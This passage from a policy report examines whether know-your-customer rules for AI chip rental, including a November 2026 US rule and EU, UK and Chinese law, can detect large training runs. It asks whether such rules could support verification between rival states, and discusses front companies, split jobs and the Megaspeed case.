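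Other doubts concern how the rule will work. WilmerHale point out that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence to continue, but does not identify exactly which prohibition the licence would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period. The rule's origins may add to the uncertainty. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

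Egan and Heim's warning about lost business also applies, though less strongly than to a complete ban, because Chinese companies can still rent up to 760 H100s at a site, and more with a licence. It is too early to know how much business American suppliers will lose, which will depend largely on how many licences the Bureau grants.

### Europe, the UK and China

The EU seems to have no comparable KYC rule for AI compute. The AI Act puts its duties on developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also document the computation used in training. The Act does not require the cloud company that rents them the chips to identify them or confirm the amount they report.

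The UK does not appear to have an equivalent either. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, concerns data centres' own security, not who rents their chips. Sanctions law in both places gives cloud companies a reason to check customers' names against official lists, but it has no compute threshold and does not require anyone to report training runs.

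China comes closer in one respect, because its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers to obtain their customers' real identities. This duty applies to small and large accounts alike, much like the identity checks in the January 2024 US proposal. The Chinese law was designed to help the police find fraudsters, and a customer's real name does not show which model the customer trained.

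### Who rented the chips, and what ran on them

The US rules would produce some of the information that a workload registry needs, but not most of it.

| Information | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | Workload registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and owners | Foreign customers | Checks to find restricted companies | All customers |
| Chips available to the customer | Not required | Needed to apply the threshold | All chips |
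| Hours of use | Expected dates of large training runs by foreigners | Not needed for the threshold | All hours, including idle time |
| Type of job | Large training runs by foreigners | Needed in a few cases | All jobs |
| Links between jobs | Not required | Not required | Needed to add up a split run |

Ownership records would be most useful for the last row, because they could reveal that the 23 customers in the earlier example share an owner. They would not help if the developer had found 23 real companies with different owners to rent chips on its behalf. A provider would then have to ask who was paying these companies and who would receive the model, as the November 2026 rule already requires when the recipient may be Chinese.

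Capacity records, like bills, show the most computing a customer could have done, but not what the chips ran. However, one exception in the November 2026 rule depends on the type of job. Providers don't need a licence to supply computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows its users. WilmerHale notes that the system must do nothing else, and that systems designed or used to generate new content do not qualify. The provider must report the arrangement to the Bureau.

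A provider that relies on this exception is making a claim about what ran on its chips, which identity checks cannot support. A Chinese social media company could truthfully give its name, its owners and the number of chips it wants, then train a language model on chips it rented for recommendations. Measuring the chips might not settle the matter, because developers also train recommender systems, and a reading that shows training would not show which kind of model it was. The provider would need records of the jobs and a way to check those records.

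## Can know-your-customer rules support verification between states?

Scher and Thiergart call KYC rules a step toward a workload registry, but they doubt that such rules would help one state check another. Their reason comes from a discussion of whether a verifier could recognise training by the number of chips a job uses. An ordinary cloud company has many unrelated customers, whereas a rival state's data centres have "effectively one customer", the state, which can split a large job into small ones and register each under a different name.

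As a precaution, a verifier looking for a secret state project has to allow for the possibility that the state is coordinating cloud customers, even though most customers of Chinese and American clouds are surely doing their own business.

### What a clean ownership record proves

A customer's identity is good evidence only if a cheat would have trouble faking it. Suppose a domestic regulator suspects that one developer is behind the 23 customers in the earlier example, who each rent about 870 chips, and puts the chance at 20%. Investigators check the ownership records and find 23 unrelated owners. Customers who really were independent would almost always produce this result. A single private developer would need 23 people or companies willing to act as fronts and keep quiet, and might manage that one time in 20. After the check, the chance that one developer is behind them all is

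(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose a foreign government has the same suspicion about 23 customers of a state's data centre. The state runs the company register and can produce 23 clean files, so the probability of seeing clean files if the suspicion is true rises from 0.05 to 1, and the chance that it is true stays at 20%. Checking the files as carefully as the regulator did would not change that. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.

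### A provider with its own interests

KYC rules rely on the provider to report on its customers. A cloud company usually has reason to do so, because hiding a violation could cost it far more than it earns from one customer. Heim and colleagues warn that this reasoning fails when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, since both profit from faster progress in AI. They compare the problem to corporations running their own banks, and suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and operating licences as remedies. Ansari points out that when a company trains models on its own chips, there is no intermediary, so there is no customer to identify under a KYC rule.

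A domestic regulator can apply those remedies because both companies are subject to its law. A foreign government holds no licence that the regulator could withdraw. Baker and colleagues assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all be working together on their government's orders. A private provider in such a country would still want to know who its customers were, at least so that it could bill them, but its government could tell it what to say to foreigners.

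### One customer or a thousand

The detection method of Seferis and Fist, which adds up each customer's jobs, also fails in this setting, because the verifier has to decide what counts as a customer and neither of the obvious definitions works.

A verifier could treat the whole state as one customer. A country with a million H100s running at 40% utilisation performs 10²⁶ operations every 2.9 days and has about 1,100 times as many chips as the 900-chip cap allows, so the method would flag it permanently. The verifier would learn from the flag only that the country has a lot of chips, and would have to go back to compute accounting, with every site in the country in a single account.

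If the verifier instead accepts the names in the registry, the state could keep each name under the cap by spreading all one million chips over about 1,150 names.

A compromise would be to treat government bodies and state-owned companies as one customer and count private companies separately. However, a government can direct a company it doesn't own. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the intelligence services when told to. The Defense Production Act also lets the United States compel companies to put its orders first. An ownership test with a 25% threshold would detect neither kind of control.

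### Inspecting another country's identity checks

The foreign verifier might ask to see the provider's files instead of relying on a summary. No existing agreement gives it that right, and the files would be weaker evidence than they seem. A file on a corporate customer contains an extract from the company register, a statement of who owns the company and copies of the owners' passports. A state that wants to deceive the verifier can set up a company and issue genuine documents for it.

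An inspector could look beyond a customer's records for evidence that it really operates, such as offices, employees and products. Renting 870 H100s for 145 days would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, which would be suspicious for a company with no staff. This check would expose a crude shell company, but a state could defeat it by using real universities and companies that already have legitimate reasons to rent chips.

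Secrecy is another obstacle. A list of everyone who rents AI chips in a country, with dates and amounts, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and each side has reason to fear how the other would use it. Heim and colleagues mention, alongside the Chinese law, that the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to demand access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Code numbers could replace the names, but between rivals, the state under suspicion would assign the numbers.

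Even friendly governments have trouble exchanging this kind of information. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American investigators had difficulty obtaining data that American companies stored abroad.

### The case for shared rules

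Heim and colleagues nevertheless argue that compute oversight needs many countries to take part. If only one country checks customers, those with something to hide will rent elsewhere, and that country will lose business and information. This argument concerns private customers who can choose between countries, so the single-customer objection does not refute it.

One proposal for allies is that providers report to the government of the customer's home country. An American cloud company with a British customer would report to the British government, which would pass agreed information to the US government. This would avoid some privacy disputes, because each government would mostly handle data about its own companies. It requires each government to trust the other's checks, which is reasonable to ask of allies but not of rivals.

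Some countries would still have reasons to stay out. Heim and colleagues compare them to Ireland, which attracted multinational companies with low taxes. They propose a "club" whose members can buy advanced chips only if they enforce its rules. The United States and its allies could run such a club as long as they control the production of these chips, although doing so might damage their own chip industry.

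The club would have much more influence over Malaysia than over China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it cannot threaten to start. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for verification, and Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. But the United States would then need a check that worked against the Chinese state, and KYC rules would not provide one.

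Ansari rates KYC as a strong fit for domestic regulation and as applicable "with caveats" to agreements between two states. Ansari also wants countries to start coordinating their KYC rules now, so that the institutions exist when better technology arrives. That seems worthwhile, as long as countries don't treat the institutions as a substitute for the technology. Well-run domestic checks would give officials in different countries practice in working together, but they would not make a state's own declarations harder to fake.

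### What banking's peer reviews have achieved

Ansari, like Heim and colleagues, points to the Financial Action Task Force as a model. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering, including standards for identifying bank customers. Members review each other through "mutual evaluations". A team of outside experts reads a country's laws, spends about two weeks interviewing officials and banks, and publishes grades for both the laws and their results. Foreign banks can become reluctant to deal with banks in countries that do badly.

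The United States and China are both members and have gone through these evaluations. So rival powers will let foreigners examine how they check customers' identities, at least for bank accounts.

In 2022, the Task Force reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws overall, up from 36% in 2012. However, 52% had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, and only 9% were getting satisfactory results in identifying them. The evaluators gave both the United States (in 2016) and China (in 2019) the lowest of four grades for preventing the misuse of companies.

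In the United States, peer pressure helped to produce a law on company ownership but could not make the government keep enforcing it. Congress passed the law in 2021, requiring most companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, and the Task Force raised the country's grade for its ownership rules in 2024. A year later, the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting.

A compute version might work better because it would cover hundreds of large customers instead of millions of small companies. But it would depend most on finding out who really owns a company, which is where banking rules have worked worst. Evaluations would also have to be more frequent, since the United States went ten years between its last two full evaluations before 2020, and the training run in this report's main example takes 145 days.

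A more basic difference is that the evaluators assess how well a government supervises its banks, and they can usually assume that it wants to catch money launderers. Their method is not designed to discover whether the government itself is laundering money through those banks. Inspectors verifying a compute agreement between rival states would have to find out whether a government was itself conducting secret training runs.

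### Three cases

How much KYC rules can contribute therefore depends on who is trying to deceive whom.

| Case | Who may be deceived | What KYC checks reveal | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private developer uses several clouds in one country | The providers and their regulator | Shared owners and, if providers pool their records, total use | A common identifier for each customer, job records, legal powers to investigate |
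| A Chinese company rents chips in Southeast Asia | The chip supplier and the US government, perhaps also the provider and the host government | The direct tenant and its declared owners | The host government's help, records of the final users and their jobs |
| A state runs a secret job in its own data centre under a US–China agreement | The other government | The names the state has chosen to declare | Physical access, independent measurements, re-running of jobs, interviews and intelligence |

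#### Several clouds in one country

KYC rules are most useful within one country. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer who splits a very large run across providers may already struggle to find enough suitable ones. The developer could use fewer providers by opening accounts under several names at each, but would then need more front companies. A regulator who suspects this can demand bank records, question directors and prosecute anyone who lied.

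The same approach can work across a border if both governments want to stop the same private actor. Suppose a criminal group performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a provider in one country and 7 × 10²⁵ at a provider in another. Each total is below a limit of 10²⁶, but their sum exceeds it. Two rival governments could discover this by comparing short lists of large customers, and neither would gain from hiding the group's name. Baker and colleagues cite the international response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that shared threats can bring rivals together quickly. The cooperation would fail if one government decided to protect the group because it was useful.

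#### Renting in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a recent and still disputed example of the second case. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that has state-backed investors and created an offshore unit in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed then spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia's chips. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times investigation, it sent chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where investigators suspected it of serving customers in China remotely. Serving them remotely was not necessarily illegal at the time.

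Nvidia looked into its customer and said that Megaspeed's owner had its headquarters outside China and that the company had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia also said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says in The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?* that it takes US export law extremely seriously and that media claims about its business lack verifiable evidence.

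Nvidia's statements, even if correct, did not establish who was using the chips. A site visit can confirm that the chips are still in Malaysia, and an ownership check can identify the company that bought them, but neither shows where the people logging in are or who they work for. The November 2026 US rule is meant to address this by requiring suppliers and data centres to ask about their customers' customers, though they still have to rely on the answers they are given.

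Ownership and control can also change, or differ from what a company declared. *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026) cites corporate records, reported by Reuters, in which Megaspeed's former chief executive became a controlling shareholder in 2023. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role in the company, but the authorities did not find enough evidence that she had taken part in suspected false declarations about server purchases. Their inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people were continuing in November 2026. Even these partial findings required a police investigation, and few chip suppliers could have reached them with a questionnaire.

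Much therefore depends on the host country. Singapore says it does not impose other countries' unilateral controls on technology but expects companies to follow the international rules that apply to them, according to Standart's *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития*. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help show how many chips are in the country and how busy they are, but not who is using them. The US Commerce Department has said it could take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

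Third countries would matter under a US–China agreement too. If inspectors were watching the data centres in both countries, either government could rent chips abroad for a forbidden run. A Malaysian provider does not take orders from Beijing or Washington, so its customer records would be more credible than either government's own. KYC checks could therefore give each government evidence about the other, although either could use front companies or put pressure on the host.

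The current US rule is not designed to support verification between states. It makes companies look for customers from 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The United States is not one of them, so China could learn nothing from these checks about what American companies were training in Malaysia. A rule that served both sides would have to cover every large tenant, and the host government or an international body would probably have to keep the records.

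#### A state's own data centre

In the third case, the customer list is another declaration by the party under suspicion, but it can still be useful because other evidence may contradict it. Baker and colleagues include financial audits and "sanity checks" among their supplementary methods, and give the example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. A verifier has to know who the customer is to notice that this is strange. Baker and colleagues add that organisations can forge financial documents, but that this is harder if employees can safely report it.

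When a registry names customers, interviewers can also ask specific questions about them. If it lists a university institute as having used 5,000 chips in June, they can ask the institute's staff what the project was, who ran it and what it produced. Large AI projects involve many people who might contradict the registry. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would probably try to use fewer people, and a state could choose them for their loyalty, but each false customer would add people who had to know the cover story.

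Scher and Thiergart similarly expect that a covert project might leave a trail of payments for chips and other equipment, which intelligence agencies could follow. Such a trail is more convincing than a customer file because some of the records are outside the state's control, for example those held by foreign suppliers. A state that already owns its chips and pays its own data centres leaves a much smaller trail.

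For stronger evidence, a verifier has to examine the computing itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple, single-purpose verification devices inside the data centres with a mutually trusted data centre. Baker and colleagues would combine security features in the chips, taps on the network and physical sensors with whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. None of the technical methods requires the customer's name. For example, a re-run can show that a job was not what the state declared, regardless of which of the 23 customers was supposed to have ordered it.
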